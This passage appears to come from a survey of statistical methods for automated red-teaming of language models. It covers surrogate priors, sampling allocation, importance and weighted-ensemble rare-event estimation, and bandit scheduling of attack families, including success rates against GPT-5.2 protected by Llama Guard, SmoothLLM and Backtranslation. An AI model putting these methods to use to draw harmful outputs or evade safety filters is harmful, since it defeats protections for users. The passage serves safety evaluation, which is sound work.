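| SVAMP (mathematics) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| ToxicChat (toxic prompts) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

The prior based on other models' scores beat random sampling on all nine datasets. Plain embeddings did worse than random sampling on DICES, StrategyQA and SVAMP, and adjusted embeddings did worse on five datasets. A likely reason is that embeddings capture a question's topic better than its difficulty. The random-sampling figures are averages over five runs, while the others are single estimates, so some of the very small errors may be partly luck.

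The prior reduced the error more than the choice of questions did. Averaged over the nine datasets, the error was 6.7 points for random sampling, 2.7 for the score-based prior with randomly chosen questions, and 1.5 when the method also chose the questions. The method's choices did not adapt to the answers, because a Gaussian process's variance does not depend on them, so the tester could have listed all the questions in advance.

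*ProEval* also uses its surrogate to search for failures, as Lee and colleagues do in their Bayesian red teaming, but the estimation results alone do not show that such a search works.

### When the other models are a poor guide

A prior learned from other models can make the search worse when the new model has a different pattern of failures, a problem called negative transfer. In the three-question example, suppose the new model fails on both A and C. After it fails on A, the surrogate lowers the predicted chance of failure on C to 10%, so a search would move away from a real failure.

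Huang and colleagues found two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 12B, whose results often differed from the others'. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score-based prior was less accurate than random sampling on four of seven datasets. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the prior's error was 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. When only two earlier models supplied the prior, the choice of models also mattered. On GSM8K, the worst pairs led to errors up to 100 times those of the best pairs, partly because the best pairs' errors were close to zero.

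Their remedy is to group models by which questions they fail on in other datasets, learn the prior only from the new model's group, and make no estimate if the group has fewer than three other models. This method made no estimate in 17 of 78 trials and had an average error of 2.7 points in the other 61. Using all the other models gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78. Since the grouping method skipped trials that were probably harder, the evidence that it improves on using every model is weak. The main benefit of grouping is that it gives a warning when there is little relevant evidence.

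*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often prompts that draw harmful replies from one model also do so from others. The study put 6,000 prompts, about half of them benign, to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Of 41,944 replies, 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful. At least one model failed on 509 prompts, but all seven failed on only 18. Models in the same family shared some weaknesses. All three Gemma models failed on 43 prompts where no other model did.

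Mishra and colleagues emphasise how much failures differ between models, but by their counts, prompts that made other models fail are also a good place to start searching. Exactly one model failed on 159 of the prompts, so the other 1,376 harmful replies, about 90% of the total, were to prompts on which at least one other model had failed. A tester who queried each model only on prompts that any of the other six had failed would have received harmful replies about 40% of the time, averaged over the seven models, which is 11 times the rate under random choice. Avoiding benign prompts explains only part of the improvement, because at most 7% of replies to prompts labelled malicious were harmful.

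The remaining 10% of harmful replies expose a flaw in a prior built only from scores. If no earlier model failed on a prompt, its starting estimate, variance and covariances are all zero. No result can then change the estimate, not even a harmful reply to that prompt. A tester can fix this by giving every prompt a small starting probability and some variance of its own.

### Starting without a known failure

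The chemistry searches described earlier began with at least one known target. Without a known target, the nearest-neighbour surrogate gives every prompt the same probability, so the greedy policy chooses among them arbitrarily. Misses help a little, because they lower the estimates for nearby prompts and push the search towards untested areas. But if only one output in 1,000 is harmful, finding the first one by random sampling takes 1,000 queries on average, which is half the budget in the running example.

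One hit may not be enough to train a more complex surrogate either. At Gemma's rate of 0.63%, random sampling would produce about 13 harmful outputs in 2,000 queries. Broadwater and Broadwater had 84 prompts on which Gemma failed to learn from, but needed 28,470 outputs to find them.

A tester can start from an existing safety classifier as well as from other models' failures. Mishra and colleagues tried five classifiers on the prompts alone, before training them on any of their data. For four of them, 5% to 8% of the replies to flagged prompts were harmful, only slightly more than the 3.6% for randomly chosen prompts. For the fifth, Prompt-Guard-2, the figure was 38%, and the prompts it flagged produced 45% of all the harmful replies. A tester could not have known beforehand which classifier would work, but could probably have found out by trying a few dozen of the prompts that each one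 flagged.

The researchers then trained the classifiers on about 30,000 labelled prompt–reply pairs and again tested them on the prompts alone. For four of the five classifiers, 46% to 49% of the prompts they flagged led to harmful replies, and they caught about 60% to 67% of all harmful replies. The researchers point out that a filter this inaccurate would mostly block safe interactions. In a search, however, a 46% hit rate is about 13 times the rate from random choice, and a false alarm wastes only one query.

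This lift is not comparable with Broadwater and Broadwater's 2.54. Half the prompts in this test were benign and therefore easy to rule out, while Broadwater and Broadwater had already removed every prompt that failed in five draws, so their surrogate had to find the remaining failures.

### Calibration when failures are rare

A surrogate is calibrated if about 5% of the outputs it gives a 5% chance of being harmful turn out to be harmful, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration matters little for the greedy policy, which only needs the outputs ranked correctly, but ENS and other planning policies need the probabilities themselves to be roughly right. Broadwater and Broadwater did not calibrate their scores and recommend them only for ranking.

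Settings that work for common targets can fail for rare ones. Suppose a tester keeps α = 0.1 from the citation search, but only 0.1% of outputs are harmful. A prompt with one hit among 20 tested neighbours gets an estimate of 1.1/21, or 5.2%. A prompt with no tested neighbours gets 10%, so the greedy policy skips the promising prompt and explores at random. Setting α to 0.001 changes the estimates to 4.8% and 0.1%, which ranks the promising prompt first.

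But a single hit would still raise a prompt with one tested neighbour from 0.1% to 50%. That is a 500-fold increase, whereas the neighbour rules in the AIR-Bench study had lifts of about two. The tester can moderate such jumps by giving the starting estimate more weight:

p = (cα + hits) / (c + tested neighbours)

With c = 20 and α = 0.001, one hit on the only tested neighbour raises the estimate to 4.9%. With a larger c, each result changes the surrogate's estimate less. The tester should choose c using data on how often similar prompts fail together.

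Changing the mix of training examples can also distort the predicted probabilities. To help their classifiers learn from few harmful examples, Mishra and colleagues sometimes raised the share of harmful examples in the training data from 3.7% to 20%. A model trained this way gives probabilities that are too high for the original pool. If the model is otherwise accurate, they can be corrected by multiplying its predicted odds by the ratio of the odds of harm in the original pool to those in the training data, here about 0.15. A prediction of 50% then becomes about 13%.

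Checking calibration at low rates takes many results. If 1,000 outputs each have a 1% chance of being harmful, usually between 4 and 16 of them will be harmful, so 1,000 results are too few to distinguish a true rate of 1% from 0.7%. Overall accuracy doesn't help, because a surrogate that labels every output safe would be right 99% of the time.

A more practical check uses the search's own queries. The tester records the surrogate's prediction before each query and later compares the sum of the predictions with the number of hits. If the predictions for 200 queries add up to 60 hits and only 20 occur, the surrogate overestimates the hit rate about threefold for the prompts the policy chooses. Some overestimation is expected because the greedy policy picks the highest estimates, which are more likely than others to be too high by chance.

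### Near-identical prompts with opposite outcomes

All these surrogates tend to give near-identical prompts near-identical estimates, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. More data on other prompts will not fully solve this if a rewording that changes the failure probability barely changes the embedding. Better embeddings may help. When Huang and colleagues compared four embedding models on StrategyQA, the error fell from 9.0 points with the smallest to 4.3 with the best, but the comparison covered only one target model and one dataset.

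A Gaussian process can allow for such differences by splitting each prompt's variance into a part it shares with similar prompts and a part of its own. In the earlier example, suppose two paraphrases share half of their variance of 0.03. If one produces a harmful output, its estimate rises from 5% to 62%, but the other's rises only to about 34%. The second estimate also remains more uncertain, which is a reason to test that paraphrase if the policy gives weight to reducing uncertainty.

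Boosted trees and logistic regression have no such separate part. If they use only a prompt's text, the prompt's own results affect its score only through the general pattern the model learns. The tester can instead use the model's prediction as the mean of a Beta prior and update that prior with the prompt's own draws, as described earlier for pairs of prompts and settings.

The tester could decide how much variance paraphrases should share by sampling several outputs for each prompt in a few dozen paraphrase pairs and measuring how often both prompts fail. Some pairs should include a prompt that has already failed, since most randomly chosen pairs would produce no failures. If paraphrases of failing prompts fail no more often than other prompts, the tester should set the shared variance to zero and judge each prompt only by its own results.

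## More prompts or more samples per prompt

A tester with a fixed number of queries can try many prompts a few times each (breadth) or a few prompts many times each (depth). Breadth usually finds more failing prompts. Depth is better when prompts are scarce or hard to prepare, or when the tester needs to know how risky a particular prompt is.

### Spreading queries or repeating them

If prompt i has failure probability p_i and receives N_i draws, the expected number of failing prompts found is

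sum over all prompts of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N_i]

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula for reasoning questions, with correct answers in place of harmful outputs.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts, of which 50 fail on 10% of draws and the rest never fail. With 1,000 queries, one draw per prompt finds 50 × 0.1 = 5 failing prompts on average. Five draws on each of 200 randomly chosen prompts find about 4.1, because the 200 include ten of the 50 on average, and each of those ten has a 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% chance of failing at least once. Five draws on every prompt find about 20, which is only about four times as many as one draw per prompt finds, for five times as many queries.

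Sampling the same prompt again is less useful than trying a new one because a second harmful output from the same prompt adds nothing to the count. If a prompt fails with probability p, then after k draws, one more draw raises the chance of having seen a failure by (1 − p)^k × p. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) also uses this formula for reasoning tasks. For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, the first draw adds 10 percentage points and the fifth adds 6.6.

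The table shows how many failing prompts repeated sampling finds, as a share of what the same number of draws would find if each used a different, equally risky prompt.

| Failure probability of the bad prompts | 5 draws each | 50 draws each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 4% |
| 10% | 82% | 20% |
| 1% | 98% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% |

So repetition is wasteful when bad prompts fail often, but it loses very little when they fail one time in a thousand.

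The cost of preparing a prompt can reverse the choice. If a new prompt costs as much as c draws, the best number of draws per prompt is the N that maximises

[1 − (1 − p)^N] / (c + N)

For p = 10%, the best N is 1 if getting a new prompt uses no resources, 11 if it uses as many as ten draws, and 25 if it uses as many as 100 draws.

A tester could also start with a few draws on every prompt and use the results to allocate the rest, as *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation* does for reasoning questions. When failures are rare, the tester learns little from this pilot round. In the 1,000-prompt pool, after five draws per prompt, about 30 bad prompts remain among the 980 that have not failed. Dropping each prompt after its first failure saves only about 45 of the 5,000 queries. To do much better, the tester needs a way to link prompts, such as a surrogate model that ranks them for deeper sampling.

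### When depth is the better choice

Some tests involve only a few prompts. A company might have 20 fixed prompts that run thousands of times a day inside its product. With a budget of 2,000 queries, the tester can draw 100 outputs from each prompt, because there are no other prompts to test.

Bounding one prompt's risk also requires sampling that prompt many times. Kaur's calculation for a whole test also applies to a single prompt, so if 299 draws in a row are harmless, the prompt's failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. One harmless draw on each of 299 different prompts would bound only their average failure probability.

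Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, try to reduce the sampling needed by learning from other prompts. They predict how many outputs it takes to get the first unsafe one, which is 1/p on average if draws are independent. A statistical model makes a cautious prediction for each prompt, and they use a separate set of calibration prompts to decide how far to correct it. The goal is a lower bound that holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%.

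Each calibration prompt gets either its full predicted number of draws, up to a cap, or none, because fewer draws could not test the prediction. The researchers choose each prompt's chance of inclusion to make the correction as precise as possible within the budget. This chance is proportional to 1/√(draws needed), up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt that needs 400 draws is half as likely to be included as one that needs 100.

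This budget can depend on the prompt, but the tester must fix it before seeing any outputs, or the guarantee no longer holds. In a test with about 30 million completions from the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the method stayed close to its 90% target at every budget. A simpler scheme that ignored the prompts gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. However, the 90% applies across all prompts. A tester can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold, so a high-stakes prompt still needs to be sampled directly.

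Forecasting what many users will encounter calls for a different allocation. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict the share of prompts that would fail at least once in k attempts, where k is much larger than the number of draws per prompt. They fit a Beta distribution to the results and always draw next from the prompt with the fewest failures, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest draws. Until every prompt has failed at least once, this rule cycles through the prompts that have not failed. A tester with no other information about the pool would search for new failing prompts in the same way, so the same queries can serve both purposes.

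For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of draws on a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the chance that a single draw fails and k is the number of attempts being forecast. This number is highest at p = 1/(2k), so sampling for a forecast of 1,000 attempts should concentrate on prompts that fail about once in 2,000 draws. Their full method gave better forecasts than earlier ones on harmful requests, mathematics and programming. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from the sampling rule, although on artificial data the rule clearly beat equal allocation when one prompt was much harder than the rest.

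If the tester instead wants to know how many prompts exceed a certain failure probability, the most useful prompts to sample are those with probabilities near that threshold. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) allocates draws greedily for this kind of question. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, with a threshold of 95%, the method kept sampling unsettled prompts and had not tried every prompt until it had used an average of four draws per prompt.

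### Improving a prompt or drawing more outputs

Many automated red-teaming tools use most of their computation to revise a prompt. Beyer and colleagues compared this with drawing more outputs, using five tools, four open-weight models and 100 harmful requests. Depending on the tool, one revision step took as much computation as drawing 35 to 392 outputs of 256 tokens (word pieces). The standard versions of these tools still draw only one output from the finished prompt.

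The researchers saved the prompt from every step and drew many outputs from each, so they could compare ways of dividing the same amount of computation between revising the prompt and drawing outputs. They matched the standard tools with the least computation by revising less and drawing 100 to 200 outputs per prompt, which cut the computation by a factor of up to 100. Eliciting more severe harm took more outputs per prompt, and the best results came near 500, the most they tried. At equal computation, drawing more outputs raised the share of requests that produced a harmful output by up to 37 percentage points.

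Taking the draws at the end, throughout the process or in a late block made little difference, probably in part because later prompts were often no better than the first. Only one tool consistently improved its prompts, though a second did so to a lesser extent. Some of the success that people attribute to revision may therefore come from more chances to draw a harmful output.

Drawing more outputs also changed which model looked safer. Against one tool, Gemma 3 1B appeared more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one draw per request, but less robust with 50. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal without any such tool. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 draws per request. After 10,000 draws, Qwen had given harmful answers to 64% of requests, compared with the 74% already reported for Llama.

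The best split could be very different when judging takes a lot of time. Drawing 150 outputs for each of 100 requests produces 15,000 outputs, which would take one person 1,250 hours to review at five minutes each. Extra draws also have diminishing returns. With unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 50 draws produced a harmful output for 46% of requests, and 1,000 draws did so for 65%. Beyer and colleagues fixed all the schedules in advance and left adaptive switching between revising prompts and drawing outputs to future work.

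### Importance sampling from a less safe model

A prompt that fails once in 10,000 draws has a 95% chance of producing no harmful output in 500. Importance sampling can estimate such a probability by drawing from a different model, called the proposal, that produces harmful outputs more often. It then weights each output to correct for the change of model:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum of h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

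Here x_1 to x_k are outputs from the proposal, and h(x_i) is 1 if the judge labels x_i harmful and 0 otherwise. The target model produces x_i with probability p(x_i), and the proposal produces it with probability q(x_i).

Suppose 10% of draws from the proposal are harmful, and each harmful output is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target. Then 500 draws produce about 50 harmful outputs, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated rate of harmful outputs under the target is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

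The weights are rarely this even. If the proposal is too different from the target, a few outputs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. If the proposal cannot produce some harmful output that the target can, the estimate misses that output. Angell and colleagues therefore made less safe versions of each target model, blended them with the original, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the version expected to give the most precise estimates.

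In tests on 313 harmful requests and five models, the method's estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It needed 500 samples to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

The 10,000 direct draws are an imprecise reference for rare failures, because ten harmful outputs in 10,000 are consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on commercial models. When the proposal produces a harmful output, testers can calculate how likely the target is to produce the same output, but they haven't observed the target doing so.

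### Moving the budget between partial outputs

Weighted-ensemble sampling draws only from the target model but reallocates the budget while the outputs are still incomplete. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted the method from physics. It works as follows:

1. The tester starts many outputs, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1.
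2. After some text, the tester groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to become harmful.
3. The tester copies some partial outputs and drops others so that each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. The tester extends the outputs and repeats steps 2 and 3 until they are complete. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the harmful outputs.

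Suppose 4 of 100 partial outputs look promising and each has a 20% chance of becoming harmful, while the other 96 have none. Direct sampling would produce 0.8 harmful outputs on average. If the tester instead continues 50 copies of the promising ones, each with weight 0.04/50 = 0.0008, about ten become harmful. The estimate is 10 × 0.0008 = 0.8%, the correct value, from more evidence. (The copies share their opening text, so they count for less than 50 independent outputs.)

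The estimate is right on average however the tester groups the outputs, but bad groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 draws. The best two versions grouped outputs by the model's internal state at first and by a toxicity score later. Direct sampling would have needed about twice as many draws to match their precision. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and using random groups was 0.18 times as efficient.

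They also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. By the same measure, its reported spread implies an efficiency of about 0.6, compared with 10- to 20-fold savings in the original tests. The results do not conflict, because the model, type of harm and proposal all differed, but they show that the savings depend heavily on the proposal. Even the best weighted-ensemble version was imprecise. With 14,336 draws per run, its estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself.

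The weighted-ensemble method's advantage over direct sampling can disappear for more common failures. On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 draws, its estimates came closer to the reference values than those from Angell and colleagues' method in all three categories in the main comparison. But in the disinformation category, where the failure probability was 2.6%, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, while direct sampling would give about 0.50. For illegal goods, where the probability was 0.25%, the standard deviation was 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for direct sampling, although five runs are too few to measure the method's standard deviation well.

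Weighted-ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another test on the story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and recalculated the probability from the same outputs. The best versions of weighted-ensemble sampling were within about 2% of the reference, while Angell and colleagues' method underestimated it by 58% because its proposal focused on the original, narrower definition.

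*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, which repeatedly rewrites the end of one output and accepts or rejects each change so that unusual outputs appear more often. A weighting step then recovers the outputs' original probabilities. The researchers used the method to study hard-to-read text from a very small story-writing model, so its value for finding harm is unknown.

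All three methods keep the prompt fixed. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the opposite case, in which the model always picks its most likely next token and only the prompt varies. They estimate the chance that a random prompt leads to a particular token, when that chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for such prompts often find none and estimate the chance as zero. The best alternative depends on how harmful each kind of error is. One method tended to overestimate, which made it a better choice when missing a failure is much worse than a false alarm.

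### Forecasting from the highest-risk prompts

A small test may also show whether more prompts from the same source are worth trying. Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probability of each tested prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values to the highest value in a much larger set of prompts. To do this, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.

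Suppose the line passes through a failure probability of 0.1% for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 1% for the top 1 in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, two-thirds of its earlier value. Because the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two-thirds again. The forecast is about 4.6% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 13% for the top 1 in 100,000.

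The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that drew 100 or 500 outputs per prompt, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would fail more than half the time.

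Ten points are not many for fitting a line, and the forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. The method also needs many samples per prompt, because it relies on measured failure probabilities. Since only the highest probabilities matter, Jones and colleagues suggest that a tester could stop sampling from a prompt once its probability is unlikely to be among them.

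They also used the forecasts to choose between two models that write test prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From 100 to 1,000 prompts by each model, they forecast which would produce the riskiest prompt if it received the whole remaining budget. Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, so it could write far fewer. The forecast chose correctly in 63% of 223 cases, a modest improvement on the 54% from always choosing the model that won more often. It was right 79% of the time when the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice matters most.

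Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with less extrapolation. They estimated failure probabilities for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share F of tested requests is below some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n new requests is above it is 1 − F^n. The predictions were close to the observed values. But if every tested request is below the level, F is 1 and the formula gives a zero chance that any new request will be above it. Jones and colleagues' line is meant to handle this case.

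### Temperature, seed and system prompt

Larsen found that changing the random seed matters more at higher temperatures. At temperature 1.0, 13% to 24% of requests received different labels across five seeds, compared with the 5% to 12% reported earlier for temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single draw matched the label based on all the draws 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends one draw at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers are meant for finding a request's usual label and are far too small for finding rare failures.

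The need for repeated draws also varied by topic. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 outputs shared a label. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. A tester could use such differences to decide which requests need more draws.

The best temperature may depend on the number of draws per prompt. In Larsen's test, the share of outputs that fully answered a harmful request was lowest at temperature 1.0, possibly because some outputs became incoherent. But when Beyer and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs per request from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful output peaked near temperature 1.0 and fell sharply above it. This fits Chouldechova and colleagues' Llama 2 results, described earlier. A low temperature may therefore suit a search with one draw per prompt,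 and a temperature near 1.0 a search with many.

The effect of system prompts is harder to predict. A short safety instruction greatly reduced failures in Broadwater and Broadwater's test of Qwen, but *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models using outside tools, found no consistent benefit from such an instruction across 13 models. The instruction lowered the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o4-mini by about 9 percentage points but raised the success rate of one type of attack by about 9 points on average across the models.

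*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) ran Gemma 3 4B on 2,622 attack prompts under each of 100 system prompts. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

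None of these studies used earlier results to choose the next temperature, seed or system prompt. *Red-Bandit* (2025) adapts to results, but it chooses between styles of attack. Nobody appears to have published a test of adaptively allocating queries across sampling settings to find harmful outputs.

Suppose three settings each produce harmful outputs on 1% of draws and a fourth on 5%. Dividing 2,000 queries equally yields 40 harmful outputs on average. A tester who tries each setting 100 times and gives the remaining 1,600 queries to the one with the most hits will choose the best setting about 90% of the time and find about 82 harmful outputs on average. In practice, the gain over an equal split could be smaller if the settings are more alike, or larger if the tester learns which setting works best for each kind of prompt.

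## Exploring and exploiting across attack families

The tester in the last example tried each of four settings 100 times and then committed to the one with the most hits. This is a simple strategy for a bandit problem, the kind of repeated choice described earlier. Many automated red-teaming systems have to make the same kind of choice among attack families, which are general ways of rewriting a harmful request. Each family is one option, and its success rate is the share of its queries that produce a harmful output.

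Learning about families takes far fewer queries than learning about prompts. A budget of 2,000 queries provides less than half a query for each of 5,000 prompts, but 200 for each of ten families, and the tester can apply the same family to many requests. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts with 16 options and applies them to benchmarks of 400 and 520 harmful requests. However, a family's success rate is an average, so it doesn't show which requests the family works on.

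### Three rules for choosing an option

Suppose a tester has spread 20 queries over three options.

| Option | Hits | Queries | Observed rate | UCB score | Thompson distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 30.0% | 0.85 | Beta(4, 8) |
| B | 2 | 7 | 28.6% | 0.94 | Beta(3, 6) |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0% | 1.00 | Beta(1, 4) |

The epsilon-greedy rule usually picks the option with the highest observed rate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all K options. The leader's total chance is therefore 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other option's chance is ε/K. With ε = 0.1, the tester queries A 93.3% of the time and B and C 3.3% of the time each. After the query, the tester updates the chosen option's rate:

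new rate = old rate + (result − old rate) / n

Here the result is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and n is the number of queries on that option, including the new one. If A misses, its rate falls to 0.30 − 0.30/11 = 27.3%, and B becomes the leader.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for options with few results and picks the highest score:

score = observed rate + c√(ln N / n)

N is the total number of queries so far, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, as in the table, the tester queries C, because three misses are weak evidence that it never works. If C misses again, its score falls to 0.87 and the next query goes to B. The choice of c matters a lot. With the 0.45 that Wen and colleagues use, A, B and C would score 0.55, 0.58 and 0.45, so the tester would query B first. This bonus shrinks as a family's results accumulate, unlike the earlier one for untested compounds,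 which depended only on an item's current probability.

Thompson sampling, mentioned earlier as a way to vary a batch, here draws a plausible success rate for each option and picks the highest:

θ ~ Beta(a + hits, b + misses)

The table uses a = b = 1. The tester would pick A about 43% of the time, B 42% and C 15%. If the three draws are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.15, the tester queries B. A hit then changes B's distribution to Beta(4, 6), which raises its mean from 33% to 40%.

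### Long-run regret and a fixed budget

Bandit researchers usually judge a rule by its regret, the number of hits it loses compared with choosing the best option every time:

regret = T × (best option's success rate) − expected hits in T queries

Suppose three options have true rates of 30%, 20% and 10%. Over 2,000 queries, the best option yields 600 hits on average and an equal split yields 400, so the equal split has a regret of 200. Even after epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε of 0.1 has found the best option, it sends a tenth of its queries to randomly chosen options, which average 20%. It therefore loses an average of 20 hits in every 2,000 queries. UCB and Thompson sampling explore less and less often, so their average loss per query shrinks towards zero.

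That guarantee concerns long runs, not tests that end after a set number of queries. If the tester in the table has one query left, C is a poor choice because no later query can use what it reveals. UCB would still pick C, because its bonus depends on how many queries the tester has made, not how many remain. ENS, by contrast, explores less as the budget runs out. A tester who uses UCB on a short budget should therefore lower c towards the end.

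Sometimes the tester wants to find the best option now and use it later, which bandit researchers call best-arm identification. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) compares this with continuing to learn while using the options. It also notes that a full comparison of 100 options on each of 1,000 requests takes 100,000 queries, while a bandit that tries only a few options per request needs a few thousand.

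Many red-teaming systems aim to get a harmful output on as many requests as possible. They try one option after another on each request and stop at the first success. The best order depends on how much the options overlap in the requests they work on. Suppose A works on requests 1 to 60 out of 100, B on requests 1 to 55, and C on requests 61 to 100. Trying A and B, the two options with the highest success rates, succeeds on 60 requests, but trying A and C succeeds on all 100. The three rules above don't account for this overlap because they score each option separately.

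### How far a ranking from earlier tests goes

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between learning and relying on past results. The researchers used a fixed library of 30 options and allowed up to five attempts on each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They tested three models without added defences, and also tested GPT-5.2 with three defences. Backtranslation works out what request a reply seems to answer and checks that request, SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of the input, and Llama Guard is a classifier that screens inputs and outputs.

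They compared four ways of ordering the options:

- Historical order ranks them by their success rates on 50 other requests, without defences.
- Language-model ranking gives GPT-4o those rates, the request, and descriptions of the options and the target model, and asks for an order. Its instructions also favour a mix of different options near the top, which may help with the overlap problem.
- Thompson sampling starts from the historical rates, draws a new order before each request, and updates the attempted options afterwards.
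- Language-model ranking with feedback adjusts GPT-4o's order according to each option's hits and misses on earlier requests.

The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded on the first attempt and within five attempts. The random-order results come from a separate test that used no historical rates and covered only the undefended models.

| Target | Random order | Historical order | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Ranking with feedback |
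|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 / 83 | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 / 74 | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 / 19 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2, Backtranslation | – | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | – | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2, Llama Guard | – | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

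Without defences, the historical order left little room for improvement. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five attempts in that order failed on only one request in 100, so no method could have beaten it by more than one percentage point. Thompson sampling did worse on the first attempt, by about 6 points on DeepSeek and 9 on Gemma, probably because it gave little weight to past results. An option with historical success rate p started at Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1), so evidence from 50 requests counted as only five results. An option with a 92% success rate therefore started with a mean of 80% and a wide spread, and the random draws often put a weaker option first.

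On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling raised first-attempt success from 36% to 43.2%, but success within five attempts differed by only 0.6 points. That difference is too small to matter, because Thompson sampling's five-attempt results varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target, when the researchers changed the order of the requests. Thompson sampling also used 31% fewer tokens on attempts than the historical order. Language-model ranking saved about 180 tokens per request on attempts, but GPT-4o processed nearly 12,000 input tokens to produce each ranking. About 90% of those were cached and therefore cheaper, but the roughly 1,200 uncached tokens still far exceed the saving.

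Collecting the historical rates also takes attempts. If the researchers ran every option once on each of the 50 earlier requests, they used 1,500 attempts per model. Testing GPT-5.2 on all 100 requests in the historical order then took only about 260 attempts. A tester who already has such records should use them, but one who has to collect them first could use most of the available attempts on the ranking.

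Thompson sampling also worked fairly well without any records. Starting with a uniform prior, it succeeded within five attempts on 64% of requests to GPT-5.2, compared with 19% for the random order and 77.6% when it had the historical rates. It reached 80% on Gemma and 96% on DeepSeek.

For the random baseline, the researchers probably used one shuffled list of options for all the requests, in which a weak option happened to come first. If they had reshuffled the options for each request, the success rate within three attempts could be at most three times the first-attempt rate, apart from chance variation, but on DeepSeek it rose from 15% to 72%. Another shuffle could have done much better or worse, so the 45-point gap between Thompson sampling and random order on GPT-5.2 only roughly measures how much learning helps.

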